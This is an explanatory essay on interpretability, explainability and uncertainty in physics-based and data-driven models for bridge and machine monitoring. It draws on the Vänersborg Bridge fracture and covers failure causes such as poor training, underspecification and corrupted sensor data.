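# Interpretability and explainability of data-driven models in engineering decisions, and trust in white-box models

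## Models used to decide on inspection and maintenance

Bridges, wind turbines and machines deteriorate in service, and the people responsible for them must decide when to inspect, repair or shut them down. They can seldom see the damage directly, so they use models to estimate a structure's condition or future behaviour from measurements. A physics-based or "white-box" model is built from physical laws and explicit assumptions. A data-driven or "black-box" model is fitted by computer to past measurements, and a person cannot readily tell from the fitted numbers how its inputs relate to its outputs. Cicirello (2024), in *Physics-Enhanced Machine Learning*, distinguishes interpretability, which concerns understanding why a model succeeds or fails, from explainability, which concerns communicating its predictions and their remaining uncertainty to the decision-maker. She also holds that people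 trust white-box models more because the cause of a failure is easier to find in them.

The Vänersborg Bridge in southwest Sweden has given engineers material for both kinds of model. It is a riveted steel railway bridge over a canal, built between 1914 and 1916, with a single leaf that tips up to let ships pass. In autumn 2021 engineers fitted it with a structural health monitoring system, which uses sensors to detect, locate and assess damage. Sixteen strain gauges measure how much the steel stretches, and five accelerometers measure vibration. Late on 9 March 2023, the readings of two neighbouring strain gauges jumped during an opening. The monitoring service raised an alarm, the bridge manager ordered an emergency inspection, and the inspectors found a large crack in a member of the counterweight truss. *Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge* (Leander, Nyman and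 colleagues, 2023) contains the records of 64 openings from before, during and after the fracture.

### The owner's choices and the cost of mistakes

After an alarm, the owner can carry on as before, send inspectors, repair the bridge, restrict traffic or close it. Owners have traditionally avoided this choice by inspecting at fixed intervals, as Hughes (2022) notes in *On Risk-Based Decision-Making for Structural Health Monitoring*. Fixed intervals waste visits on sound structures. They can also miss an imminent failure, because many kinds of damage do not progress at a steady rate.

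How much monitoring improves on this depends on what it reveals about damage. Hughes uses five levels, each more useful to the owner than the last but harder to reach: whether there is damage, where it is, what type it is, how extensive it is, and how it will progress. The fifth level includes remaining useful life, the time left before a component can no longer do its job safely. The Vänersborg alarm showed that there was damage and, because the two gauges were close to the crack, gave some indication of where.

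An owner can go wrong by leaving a failing bridge open or by closing a sound one. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, put prices on both mistakes for Vänersborg. They add up rebuilding, deaths, the running cost of sending trains on a detour, and the time that passengers and freight lose. With their assumed values (ten trains a day, a 50 km detour, 365 days of disruption) the formulas give roughly these totals:

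| | Bridge does not fail | Bridge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps it open | nothing | €5.4 million, plus €1.67 million for each death |
| Owner closes it after a warning | €4.3 million | €5.4 million |

Rebuilding accounts for only about €1.1 million of this. A year of needless detours costs nearly four times as much, so the main reason to close early is the risk to lives. But the needless closure is expensive largely because it lasts a year. At these rates a day without trains costs about €12,000, so an owner who can get an inspector to the suspect member within two days pays a small fraction of the sum in the table.

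### From physical laws to a prediction

The simplest physics-based model of a bridge is a weight on a spring. It includes the load F, the mass m, the stiffness k (the force needed to push the spring in by one metre) and damping, which makes vibrations die away. By Newton's second law, the load equals mass times acceleration, plus damping times velocity, plus stiffness times displacement. An engineer who supplies the load and the three properties can solve this equation for the movement at every moment. Under a steady load, the displacement is F/k, so a bridge twice as stiff sags half as far. For a real bridge, engineers divide the structure into many small pieces, each with its own stiffness and mass, and a computer solves all the equations together.

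After a push, a weight on a spring bounces at its natural frequency, which with light damping is (1/2π)√(k/m), where k is the spring's stiffness and m is the mass. A crack lowers a structure's stiffness and so lowers its frequency, but because of the square root, a 1% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by only about 0.5%. A real structure has many natural frequencies, one for each shape in which it can vibrate, and local damage may barely change some of them. When engineers strengthened the deficient connections of KW51, a steel railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium, fourteen of its natural frequencies changed by only 0.3 to 2.7%, according to Yan (2026) in *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring*.

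Engineers can also use physical laws to estimate remaining useful life. Li and colleagues use the Paris–Erdogan law, which describes how much a crack deepens with each loading cycle. The growth per cycle is a material constant multiplied by a power of ΔK, a measure of how severely the load stresses the crack tip. ΔK is proportional to the swing in stress during the cycle and to the square root of the crack's depth. The power is about 3, so doubling the swing in stress makes the crack grow eight times as fast. The engineer takes the stress swings from strain gauges, assumes a starting depth, and calculates how many cycles the crack will take to reach a critical depth, which Li and colleagues put at 15 mm on average.

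That calculation needs the stresses in only one member. A model of the whole bridge would need a complete description of its members, which Leander and colleagues call infeasible because the design is complex and the available drawings document it poorly. They judge their records suitable for data-driven methods instead.

### From measurements to a prediction

Yan applied one such method to the Vänersborg accelerometers. The program cuts each record into one-minute windows and turns each window into an image of how much vibration occurs at each frequency. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds a set of typical patterns that it can mix to rebuild the images of the undamaged bridge. For Vänersborg it kept 1,348 patterns. These are the model's fitted parameters, and no engineer assigned any of them a physical meaning. The program then tries to rebuild the image of each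 new minute of vibration from the same patterns. A large error means that the minute does not resemble the records of the undamaged bridge, and if the error exceeds a threshold, the program counts the minute as an anomaly.

Choosing the patterns is called training, and the records used for it are the training data. A model should be judged on how well it generalises, meaning how well it performs on data not used in training, because a table that stored every past reading would reproduce the training data perfectly. Yan therefore randomly split the records from before the fracture, using 60% for training, 20% for setting the alarm threshold and 20% for testing. The test data also included all the records from after the fracture.

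The detector worked much better on KW51 than on Vänersborg. On KW51 it flagged 35% of the minutes from before the strengthening, when the connections were still deficient, and raised false alarms on about 1% of the minutes from after it. On Vänersborg it flagged 9 of the 400 windows recorded after the fracture (about 2%) and 31 of the 720 undamaged ones (about 4%), so its alarms were no help in detecting the crack. Yan had used only the accelerometers, whereas the jump in March 2023 showed most clearly in the strain gauges.

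The engineer still has to choose some settings, such as the window length and frequency band. Yan's first settings detected neither the KW51 change nor the fracture, and Yan revised them using what was already known about both. The KW51 results are therefore probably somewhat better than a first attempt on an unfamiliar bridge would be. Moving a trained model to another structure is harder still. Conventional learning methods assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* (2025) points out that data from different structures usually violate that assumption.

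### Two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers call natural variability aleatory uncertainty. Examples are the weight of each future freight train and the temperature of the steel when it crosses. More measurements give a better estimate of the spread, but they never reduce it to a single value. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, a crack has one particular depth today, and the owner is uncertain about it only because no one has measured it. Cicirello explains that enough informative data could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty to a single value.

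Under the crack-growth law, the remaining life depends strongly on the crack's starting depth. With a power of exactly 3 and the critical depth of 15 mm, a crack that starts at 2 mm reaches the critical depth after about 60% as many load cycles as one that starts at 1 mm. Li and colleagues assume an average starting depth of 1 mm, with a spread in which about one crack in seven is deeper than 2 mm.

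Inspection can reduce an owner's uncertainty about the size of a crack, but not about the weights of next year's trains. To deal with uncertain loads, the owner has to strengthen the member, limit the loads or accept a margin of safety. The same property can belong to either kind of uncertainty, depending on the question. Steel strength varies between deliveries for someone designing a hundred bridges, but the steel in one old bridge has a fixed strength that its owner doesn't yet know.

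### Why useful data are scarce

Cawley writes, in a review quoted by Yan, that monitoring systems produce "terabytes of data every day", but Cicirello argues that the volume of useful data is still usually limited. The Vänersborg files support her point. Each sensor delivers 200 readings a second, so the data from the 64 published openings include well over a hundred million readings, but only one fracture. Leander and colleagues describe this fracture as one of few registered cases of actual damage in a structure in service.

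To make up for the shortage, researchers deliberately damaged the Z24, a concrete road bridge in Switzerland, in the late summer of 1998, before it was demolished. *SpectralTCN*, a paper on a neural network for damage detection, lists what they did, including lowering a pier in steps to 95 mm and rupturing 4 of 16 steel tendons. More recently, a German project built a 45-metre concrete research bridge to simulate common deficiencies and sensor faults. Jansen, Herbers and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring data of the openLAB research bridge*, justify the effort by the lack of real data and by two bridge collapses, in Genoa in 2018 and in Dresden in 2024.

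Labels, which record the structure's condition when the sensors took a reading, are also scarce. Labels for damage come mostly from inspections, and *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) describes them as expensive or difficult to obtain. They can also arrive late. Li and colleagues studied a cable-stayed bridge in China where a manual inspection found ruptured wires in the sixth year of monitoring. The wires may have broken some time before the inspection, so the label for the preceding months is in doubt. Even the Z24 records, where the damage was deliberate, involve some guesswork. Of 3,932 observations, 457 date from after the damage began, and *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) assumes that the first half of these represent early damage and the second half advanced damage.

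Repairs make old records obsolete. The Vänersborg owner strengthened the cracked member and the corresponding one on the other side, which changes how the truss carries load. A model trained on earlier openings therefore describes the bridge as it was before the repair. On KW51, Yan's detector picks up the strengthening itself, so a detector trained before the work could well have raised alarms about a successful repair.

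The shortage of measurements also affects physics-based models. Hughes observes that engineers need measurements to check that such a model represents the real structure. Models of damaged bridges are hard to check because almost nobody has measured a damaged bridge.

### "Accurate-but-wrong" predictions

With such thin evidence, what Cicirello calls "accurate-but-wrong" predictions can go undetected. These are, roughly, predictions that agree with the available measurements but mislead the person making the decision. In data-driven models, she attributes this risk to reliance on correlations, use outside the conditions for which the model was validated, and uncertainty in the measurements and settings. Yan's detector is a fair example. Most owners can test a detector only on records from the undamaged structure. At Vänersborg, such an owner would have seen the detector raise no alarm in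 96% of the test windows and might reasonably have installed it, but it would then have missed the crack.

Cicirello says the same of physics-based models, which can be accurate but wrong even where the physics is correct, because the loads, materials, geometry or supports are uncertain. Suppose an engineer models a bridge as a weight on a spring and sets both the stiffness and the mass 10% too high. The natural frequency depends only on their ratio, so the model matches the measured frequency exactly, yet it underestimates by 9% how far the bridge sags under a train. Measuring the sag under a locomotive of known weight would expose the error, and the engineer would have only a few values to check. Yan could also offer a reason for the missed fracture, which is that a crack in a single member has little effect on a general picture of the bridge's vibration. But that reason came from knowledge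 of the bridge and its sensors and could not have been found by reading the 1,348 patterns.

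## What interpretability and explainability mean in engineering

Suppose the manager of the Vänersborg Bridge had relied on Yan's detector in March 2023. Its developer would have wanted to know why it missed the crack. The manager would have needed to know how strongly the absence of alarms indicated that the bridge was sound. The absence of alarms was hardly any evidence of this, because the detector was no more likely to raise an alarm after the fracture than before it. In Cicirello's terms, the developer's question is about interpretability and the manager's is about explainability.

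### Cicirello's definitions and causes of failure

Cicirello defines interpretability as the ability to understand why a model would succeed or fail at a specific task, such as predicting a particular output. Explainability "focuses on communicating the predictions to support critical decision making". For this, she says, people must be able to understand the prediction, and the remaining uncertainty must be quantified, so that an owner can operate the structure safely and plan inspections and maintenance.

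She connects interpretability with trust through the causes of failure. When a data-driven model fails, she names four causes that may be hard to identify straight away:

- a sub-optimal model, for instance one that fits its training data too loosely or too closely
- corrupted or uninformative measurements
- correlations that do not hold in other conditions
- confounders, such as temperature, whose influence the model has not separated from that of damage

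She names incorrect physical parameters and incorrect modelling assumptions as the two causes for a white-box model. Her example of an assumption is that the structure is linear and time-invariant, meaning that doubling the load doubles the response and that the structure will behave next year as it does today, which is not true of a corroding bridge.

Cicirello hedges this claim, writing that the modeller can "potentially" link a white-box failure directly to one of the two causes. The modeller knows what went into the model, but an owner who receives only the results may be no more able to make that link than the user of a neural network. She also writes that people would place more trust in white-box predictions, but she reports no experiment that tests this.

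The contrast between four causes and two also depends partly on how she groups them. Elsewhere in the paper she divides the error of both kinds of model into errors in the model's form and errors in its parameters. For physics-based models she adds errors in the input, such as a simplified traffic load, which do not fit neatly under either white-box cause. Bad measurements can affect physics-based models too, because an engineer who adjusts a stiffness to match a faulty sensor will get the stiffness wrong. The more important difference is whether an engineer can check a suspected cause of error. An engineer can measure the stiffness of a bridge's support, but none of the 1,348 patterns in Yan's detector corresponds to anything that an engineer could check on site.

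### What other authors mean by the same words

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish models that people can read from explanations that a separate method adds afterwards. In *Interpretability versus Explainability*, Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs (2022) describe interpretable machine learning as building "glass-box" models, and explainable artificial intelligence as trying to understand a black box through a second model or through scores for its inputs. By these definitions, a short decision tree that sends an inspector whenever vibration and temperature both exceed set limits is interpretable, while a neural network with a chart of the sensor readings that most influenced its output is explainable. Cicirello would not call the network explainable because of that chart, since the chart doesn't show how far off the prediction might be.

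In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) nearly reverses Cicirello's terms. He defines an explanation as an account of the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation as what the output means to the person who has to decide. In his example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. In Cicirello's vocabulary, the account of the fuel flow belongs to interpretability and the advice to see a mechanic belongs to explainability, though the advice would not fully qualify without some measure of how likely a real fault is.

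Broniatowski and Cicirello also disagree about whether users should see a model's numbers. He draws on psychological research which holds that people prefer to base decisions on the least precise description that still makes a meaningful distinction. In another of his examples, a model estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's infection is bacterial. He wants the physician to be told, without the percentage, that antibiotics would almost certainly not help and could do harm. Cicirello wants the number kept. She is probably right in the case of a bridge owner, who needs a probability to weigh a closure costing millions against possible deaths. A signaller who only has to hold the trains needs only the instruction. Broniatowski himself recommends fitting the output to the user.

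Physicists have a third usage. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses interpretability to mean understanding a model's structure, and explainability to mean relating that structure to existing knowledge of the subject. Its example is the formulas that astronomers fit to the density of dark-matter halos, the clouds of unseen matter around galaxies. It is easy to see how each parameter changes the curve, but nobody can explain why the curve has that particular shape, so the formulas are interpretable without being fully explainable. Similarly, the crack-growth law that Li and colleagues applied at Vänersborg is easy to read, but its constant and its exponent of about 3 come from tests on steel, not from a derivation.

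Gambhir and colleagues add that there are generally no models that are explainable but not interpretable, since a person must understand some part of a model before relating it to anything else. This follows from their definitions but not from Cicirello's, because an owner can understand a prediction and its error range without knowing how the model arrived at them.

Engineers who use machine learning to find equations in data often call the result interpretable because it is short. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reject this. For them a learned model is interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model that someone has derived in that way. They imagine fitting an equation to the deflection u of a beam that is fixed at one end and loaded with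 a force F at the other:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening of a beam that has already bent a long way. Anyone who knows beams will also see that the equation is not valid above F = λ₁/(2λ₂), where it predicts that a larger force bends the beam less. With λ₁ = 2 mm/kN and λ₂ = 0.05 mm/kN², for example, the predicted deflection peaks at 20 mm under 20 kN and falls to 15 mm under 30 kN.

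Rowan and Doostan then let F stand for hours of study and u for performance in an examination. The equation is just as short, but the reader can no longer tell what its terms represent or whether the downturn is an error. So the beam equation was readable because the reader knew about beams. They make the same point about Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were brief and accurate but could not be interpreted by anyone until Newton derived them some 70 years later.

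Rowan and Doostan's definition also includes some large models. A neural network that relates the deformation of a rubber-like material to the elastic energy stored in it counts as interpretable, because stored energy has a definite place in the theory of solids. This definition is looser than Cicirello's, since an engineer would know what quantity the network represents but not why it was wrong at a particular deformation. What Rowan and Doostan call interpretability is closer to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability.

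### What counts as a white box

Cicirello calls physics-based models white-box because their assumptions, approximations and causal relations are "inherently visible". This is clearly true of a model of a weight on a spring. It is less obvious for a finite-element model of a bridge, which divides the structure into many small pieces. If the pieces meet at 100,000 points, and each point can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, the model has 600,000 unknowns. An engineer can read any one of the equations, but nobody can follow by hand how a slightly softer support changes the stress in a member fifty metres away.

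Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, trace the confusion over these terms to two competing definitions. The traditional definition classifies models by origin, with white-box models coming from prior knowledge and black-box models from data. The newer one classifies them by whether a person can understand them. Under both definitions, Hooke's law, by which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, is a white box and a deep neural network is a black box. But the definitions give different results for a finite-element model, which comes from known laws but is too complex to follow, and for a decision tree, which comes from data but is easy to read. Boos and colleagues propose calling the finite-element model "human-grey" and the decision tree "data-grey". The distinction is useful, but the names are unfortunate, because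 most engineers already use "grey-box" for hybrid models that combine physical equations with learned parts.

Some engineers do not call large simulations white-box models. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe the simulators used for complex systems as "fundamentally opaque" black boxes, including those built from physical equations. They also cite the Lorenz system as a small model that is opaque. It consists of three short equations first used to study convection in the air. Anyone with some calculus can read the equations, but the motion they produce is so irregular that reading them gives little idea of what will happen.

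Philosophers of science call this epistemic opacity. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) describes it as the view that no human can know all the elements of a simulation that affect whether its results are justified. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that it applies to simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and adds that a model can be opaque to some users and not to others. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likewise defines a black box relative to a person, who may be a developer, a subject expert or an ordinary user. This fits engineering practice, where the engineer who built a finite-element model knows which supports it treats as perfectly rigid, but the owner who receives a coloured picture of the stresses usually doesn't.

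Cicirello's claim holds in part. Large physics-based models are not white-box if the term means that a person can follow the whole calculation. But finding the cause of a failure requires a list of assumptions that someone can change one at a time and compare with measurements, and a finite-element model has such a list. The computer calculates the model's 600,000 unknowns, but the engineer may have chosen only a few dozen quantities, such as the stiffness of the steel, the thickness of the plates and the type of each support. Broniatowski makes a similar point about old rule-based computer systems: wrong rules may produce wrong conclusions, but a person can at least determine how the system reached them.

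Gambhir and colleagues hold that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size, so they would resist drawing a sharp line here. They compare a deep network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose code anyone can inspect and whose output is predictable in principle but not in practice. Size does matter, and a finite-element model with hundreds of doubtful supports may be harder to diagnose than a network with ten parameters. But it also matters what the parameters refer to. Opacity need not rule out relying on a model. *Grounds for trust* (2019) accepts that simulations are opaque and sets out a framework for claiming knowledge from them anyway.

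The same model can therefore carry contradictory labels, depending on the author:

| Model | One label | A different label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | White-box, because a person can follow the sum (Broniatowski) | Black-box by tradition, because the weights come from data (Boos and colleagues) |
| Decision tree | Transparent (Palar and colleagues) | Data-grey (Boos and colleagues) |
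| Neural network for elastic energy | Interpretable, because the energy has a physical meaning (Rowan and Doostan) | Black-box, like deep networks in general (Namatēvs and colleagues) |
| Large finite-element model | White-box, because its assumptions are visible (Cicirello) | Black-box (Palar and colleagues) or human-grey (Boos and colleagues) |

### How the two properties come apart

In Cicirello's senses, a model can have either property without the other:

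| | The prediction comes with its uncertainty (explainable) | The prediction comes without it (not explainable) |
|---|---|---|
| **An engineer can find out why it fails (interpretable)** | A crack-growth calculation that gives the probability of the crack reaching 15 mm before the next inspection | A beam formula that gives a stress of 180 megapascals and no error range |
| **An engineer cannot readily find out (not interpretable)** | A neural network that gives a gearbox 300 to 500 more hours, with 90% intervals that have proved right for about 90% of similar gearboxes | Yan's detector, which either raises an alarm or does not |

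The beam formula shows why a readable model is not enough. Suppose it calculates a stress of 180 megapascals in a member whose limit is 200, and its errors are normally distributed around zero. If the standard deviation of the errors is 5% of the calculated stress, the chance that the true stress exceeds the limit is about 1%. If it is 20%, the chance is about 29%. The formula and its answer are the same in both cases, so an owner who sees only the answer cannot tell whether to have the member inspected.

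Nobody can say why the network predicted that the gearbox would fail in 300 to 500 hours, but the operator can still plan around that interval. If failures come before the predicted intervals as often as after them, only about one gearbox in twenty will fail before a replacement at 300 hours. But the intervals' record of accuracy comes from gearboxes that ran under certain loads with a certain lubricant. If the operator changes the lubricant, that record may no longer apply, and nobody can find out by reading the network. A readable model can show where it is likely to fail. Gambhir and colleagues note that anyone who knows the form of Newton's law of gravitation knows to distrust it at vanishingly small distances, where the predicted force grows without limit.

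Cicirello's definition of explainability requires both understanding and a number, so a supplier can also meet only half of it. The supplier might deliver a well-calibrated probability distribution that the owner cannot understand, or a plain sentence such as "the bearing is probably fine" that the owner understands but cannot weigh against the cost of a breakdown.

### What a model "knows" and what it does not

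In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue that people who make decisions with the help of an AI system need an explanation of its output, which shows them what the system "knows", and an estimate of its uncertainty, which shows them what it does not. Their example is a military analyst who uses a neural network to identify enemy vehicles in photographs.

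In one photograph, the explanation shows that the network relied on the vehicle's camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so suspects a mistake. An uncertainty estimate alone might well have missed it, since the pattern was in the training data. Another photograph shows a camouflage pattern that the enemy has just introduced. Here the explanation may be meaningless, because the network has learned nothing about such images, but a high uncertainty gives the analyst reason to disregard the answer.

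The scenario is invented, and Tomsett and colleagues call it somewhat contrived, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it. The argument also applies to bridges, where an explanation might show that a damage detector responds mainly to cold weather, and an uncertainty estimate might show that the current load is unlike any in the detector's training data.

Interpretability can also help engineers find gaps in a stated uncertainty, which covers only the sources of error that somebody included. Cicirello warns that if a modeller overlooks a source, the total uncertainty can be too small. Suppose an engineer calculates the life of a crack from a range of starting depths but treats the stresses from traffic as exact. The resulting interval will be too narrow. Nobody could tell this from the interval alone, but a colleague who reads the equations could notice that the stresses have no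 spread.

### Is "explainability" the right word?

Cicirello's definition has some merit because it ties explanation to the person who has to act. Under her definition, a supplier can't explain a prediction just by showing how the software works, and neither can an engineer by giving the owner only a number.

The drawback is that almost everyone else uses the word differently. Palar and colleagues write that explainability and uncertainty quantification complement each other but "should not be confused", since explainability helps people interpret and diagnose a model, while uncertainty quantification measures how reliable its predictions are. Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish the two. Cicirello presents her terms as an extension of machine-learning concepts, for which she cites a textbook by Christoph Molnar, and a reader who knows those concepts could easily miss that her definition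 includes quantified uncertainty.

An owner who orders an "explainable" monitoring system, meaning one that reports its uncertainty, may pay for one that ranks the sensors by influence but gives no error range, because the supplier used the word in its usual machine-learning sense. Cicirello is right about what owners need, but "explainability" is a poor name for it outside her own paper. A contract would do better to require that every prediction of remaining life come with a 90% interval, and that the supplier show how often such intervals have contained the true life on comparable machines.

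## Failures caused by poor training and bad measurements

A data-driven model can fail because training produced a poor model from adequate data, or because the data were bad. Cicirello lists these as the first two of four causes of black-box failure. The distinction matters because an engineer can often fix poor training at the computer, whereas bad data may require new measurements on the structure.

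### What training does

Training starts from n records. Each consists of inputs x, such as sensor readings, and the correct answer y, such as a deflection or a remaining life. A loss function measures how far the model's answer f(x) is from y, and a common choice is the squared difference. As Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, explain, a large number of learning methods search for the model f with the smallest value of

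(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + complexity(f)

The sum is the average loss over the training data, and the last term penalizes complicated models. The engineer wants a small average loss on future records, but nobody can calculate that in advance.

The training loss is a better guide when there are many records and few models to choose from. Suppose the computer picks one of 1,000 possible alarm rules, and the rule makes no mistakes on the training data. Rudin and Carlson give a limit on how much worse it may do later. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of mistakes on new records exceeds the share in training by no more than

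√[(ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where |F| is the number of rules. For δ = 5%, the limit is 7 percentage points with 1,000 records and 31 with only 50. The formula assumes that the records are independent and come from the same conditions as the future ones. Hourly readings from one bridge are not independent, because each hour is much like the last, so 1,000 of them are worth fewer than 1,000 in the formula.

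A computer cannot try every possible combination of a neural network's parameter values, so training starts with random values and adjusts them. The program takes a small batch of records, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this with further batches, usually passing through all the data many times.

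### How training goes wrong

Training adjusts a model in small steps that each reduce the error, so it can end at a local minimum, where every slight change makes the fit worse although a much better solution lies further away. This can happen even with one parameter. Suppose a sensor records one second of a 4 Hz vibration, and a program has to find only the frequency. If the program starts at 4.5 Hz, it moves in small steps to 4 Hz and fits the data perfectly. If it starts at 5 Hz, it moves upward because the error falls in that direction, and it stops at about 5.2 Hz.

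An engineer would notice this mistake by plotting the two waves together, but no such plot exists for the parameters of a large network. Rudin and Carlson warn that deep networks are sensitive to their starting values and to how the optimizer takes its steps. Many other methods, such as logistic regression, don't have this problem, because their loss has no local minima other than the global minimum.

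The usual sign of a bad local minimum is a training error that stays high, but slow training looks the same for a while. *Eddeep* (2026), a paper on correcting distortions in MRI scans, trained one network from six random starting points. In most runs the error began to drop after 4 to 12 passes through the data, but in one it stayed flat for 47. All six runs ended at practically the same error. Someone who stopped the slow run after 40 passes could have wrongly concluded that the network was stuck or too simple.

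A model that is too simple underfits, which means it cannot follow the pattern in the data. Suppose an engineer applies loads of 0, 1 and 2 to a component and measures deflections of 0, 1 and 4. The best straight line through these points is y = 2x − 1/3. It misses all three, and at a load of 4 it predicts about 7.7, where the curve y = x² gives 16. Underfitting is usually easy to notice because the model makes errors even on its training data. Rare failures are an exception. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses data with a failure rate of 3.3%, so a model that never predicted a failure would be right 96.7% of the time.

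Overfitting is the opposite mistake, in which a model reproduces accidental errors in the data. Suppose the component follows y = x² exactly, but the gauge reads 1.5 instead of 1 at a load of 1. A curve with two adjustable numbers, y = ax² + bx, passes through all three readings if a = 0.5 and b = 1, but at a load of 4 it predicts 12 when the true value is 16. A curve with one adjustable number, y = ax², misses two of the readings but predicts about 16.5 at the same load.

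Engineers look for overfitting by plotting learning curves, which show the error on the training records and on separate validation records after each pass through the training data. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises, the model has begun to fit chance patterns in the training records. A common remedy is early stopping, which ends training when the validation error stops falling. A test on new records will normally expose overfitting too, unless data leakage has let information from the test records into the training data.

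### Models that fit equally well

Suppose now that all three readings are exact. The curve y = x² passes through them, and so does

y = x² + 0.5x(x−1)(x−2)

because the added term is zero at loads of 0, 1 and 2. At a load of 4, the plain curve predicts 16 and the longer one 28. Any other number could replace the 0.5 and the fit would still be perfect, so the three readings put no limit at all on the prediction at 4.

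New readings at loads between 0 and 2 would hardly help distinguish the curves, since they never differ by more than 0.2 in that range. At a load of 1.5 they predict 2.25 and 2.06, and an ordinary gauge might not detect the difference. A single reading at a load of 3 would be enough, because the curves predict 9 and 12 there.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same conditions as the training data. They trained models for medical imaging, language and other tasks, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. Models that scored the same on the ordinary test behaved differently in stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular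 weakness.

They also explain how to recognise the problem by comparing models trained in the same way. If a flaw in the data forces every accurate model to make a certain mistake, all of these models should make it. If they make different mistakes, the data did not determine how the model should behave, and its behaviour depended on arbitrary details of the training procedure.

### What happens when engineers train again

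Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, trained the same type of network five times on each of three public datasets. The network has about 472,000 parameters and does two jobs, classifying a machine's condition and predicting its remaining life. The researchers kept the training and test records fixed and changed only the seed. These are the lowest and highest results of the five runs:

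| Data | Conditions classified correctly | R² for remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated jet engines | 82.8 to 85.6% | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| A bearing run until it failed | 20.2 to 52.4% | −0.29 to 0.01 |
| A hydraulic test rig | 72.0 to 73.4% | −1.06 to 0.36 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. A negative value is worse than that.

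The seed hardly affected the results for the engines. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) also found little variation between seeds for a different network trained on the same engine data. For the bearing, however, one run classified 52.4% of the test records correctly and the other four averaged 20.5%, which is worse than guessing among the three possible conditions. A developer who trained the network only once could have reported the 52.4% figure or a much lower one in good faith.

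The learning curves for the best bearing run show overfitting. Within five passes through the data, accuracy on the validation records dropped to about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the training records kept climbing. The drop did not trigger the stopping rule because the rule monitored only the error in remaining life. Shamim and colleagues suggest treating fewer than roughly 1,000 to 10,000 independent training windows (short stretches of sensor data) as high-risk for this type of network. The engines supplied 11,400 windows and the bearing 368. The limit is a rough guide because the study covered only three datasets. But few owners have thousands of independent records of damage, so most would be well below it.

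What changes between runs also matters. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* also uses five seeds, but reshuffles the training and test records each time, so its results reflect random variation from both the training and the data split. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), on medical imaging, concludes that if two runs of one model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a supplier needs stronger evidence than usual to claim that its model beats a competitor's.

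A clear case of underspecification comes from Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. They trained forecasting models on unaltered sensor data and then tested them with eight kinds of simulated sensor fault. On one task, predicting air pollution in Beijing six hours ahead, a network called PatchTST had almost the same error on clean data with three different seeds, between 0.330 and 0.338. Under the most damaging fault, the error rose to 1.35 and 1.38 times the clean value for two of the seeds, and to 3.46 times for the third.

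For the third seed, Windmann and colleagues compared the 14 versions whose validation loss was within 3% of the best. The version with the best validation score was the most sensitive to sensor faults. Spikes harmed it most, whereas random noise did the most harm to ten of the others. The seed also affected which settings the search tried, so the starting values alone may not explain the difference. Such a large difference was not typical. In 18 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, the ratio of error on faulty data to error on clean data varied by less than 0.12 between seeds. The other two combinations could not be identified from their scores on clean data.

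### When the measurements are wrong

Cicirello says that data-driven modelling assumes informative, accurate and reliable data. Corrupted measurements are not accurate or not reliable. In Marafini, Zini and colleagues (2026), *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring*, of which Cicirello is a co-author, the researchers simulated three years of hourly measurements on a steel beam and added seven kinds of fault to the accelerometer records:

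- drift, in which the reading gradually moves away from the true value
- bias, a constant offset
- isolated spikes
- a wrong gain, which multiplies the signal by 1.1 to 3.1
- added noise
- missing data
- a detached cable, which produces a slow wave that dies away

The harm from each fault depends on which signal features the model uses. A wrong gain makes the beam's vibration amplitude appear up to three times as large but leaves its natural frequency unchanged, so it would mislead a detector that relies on amplitude but not one that relies on frequency. A loose sensor mounting, which the benchmark leaves out, can alter both the measured amplitude and the frequency response.

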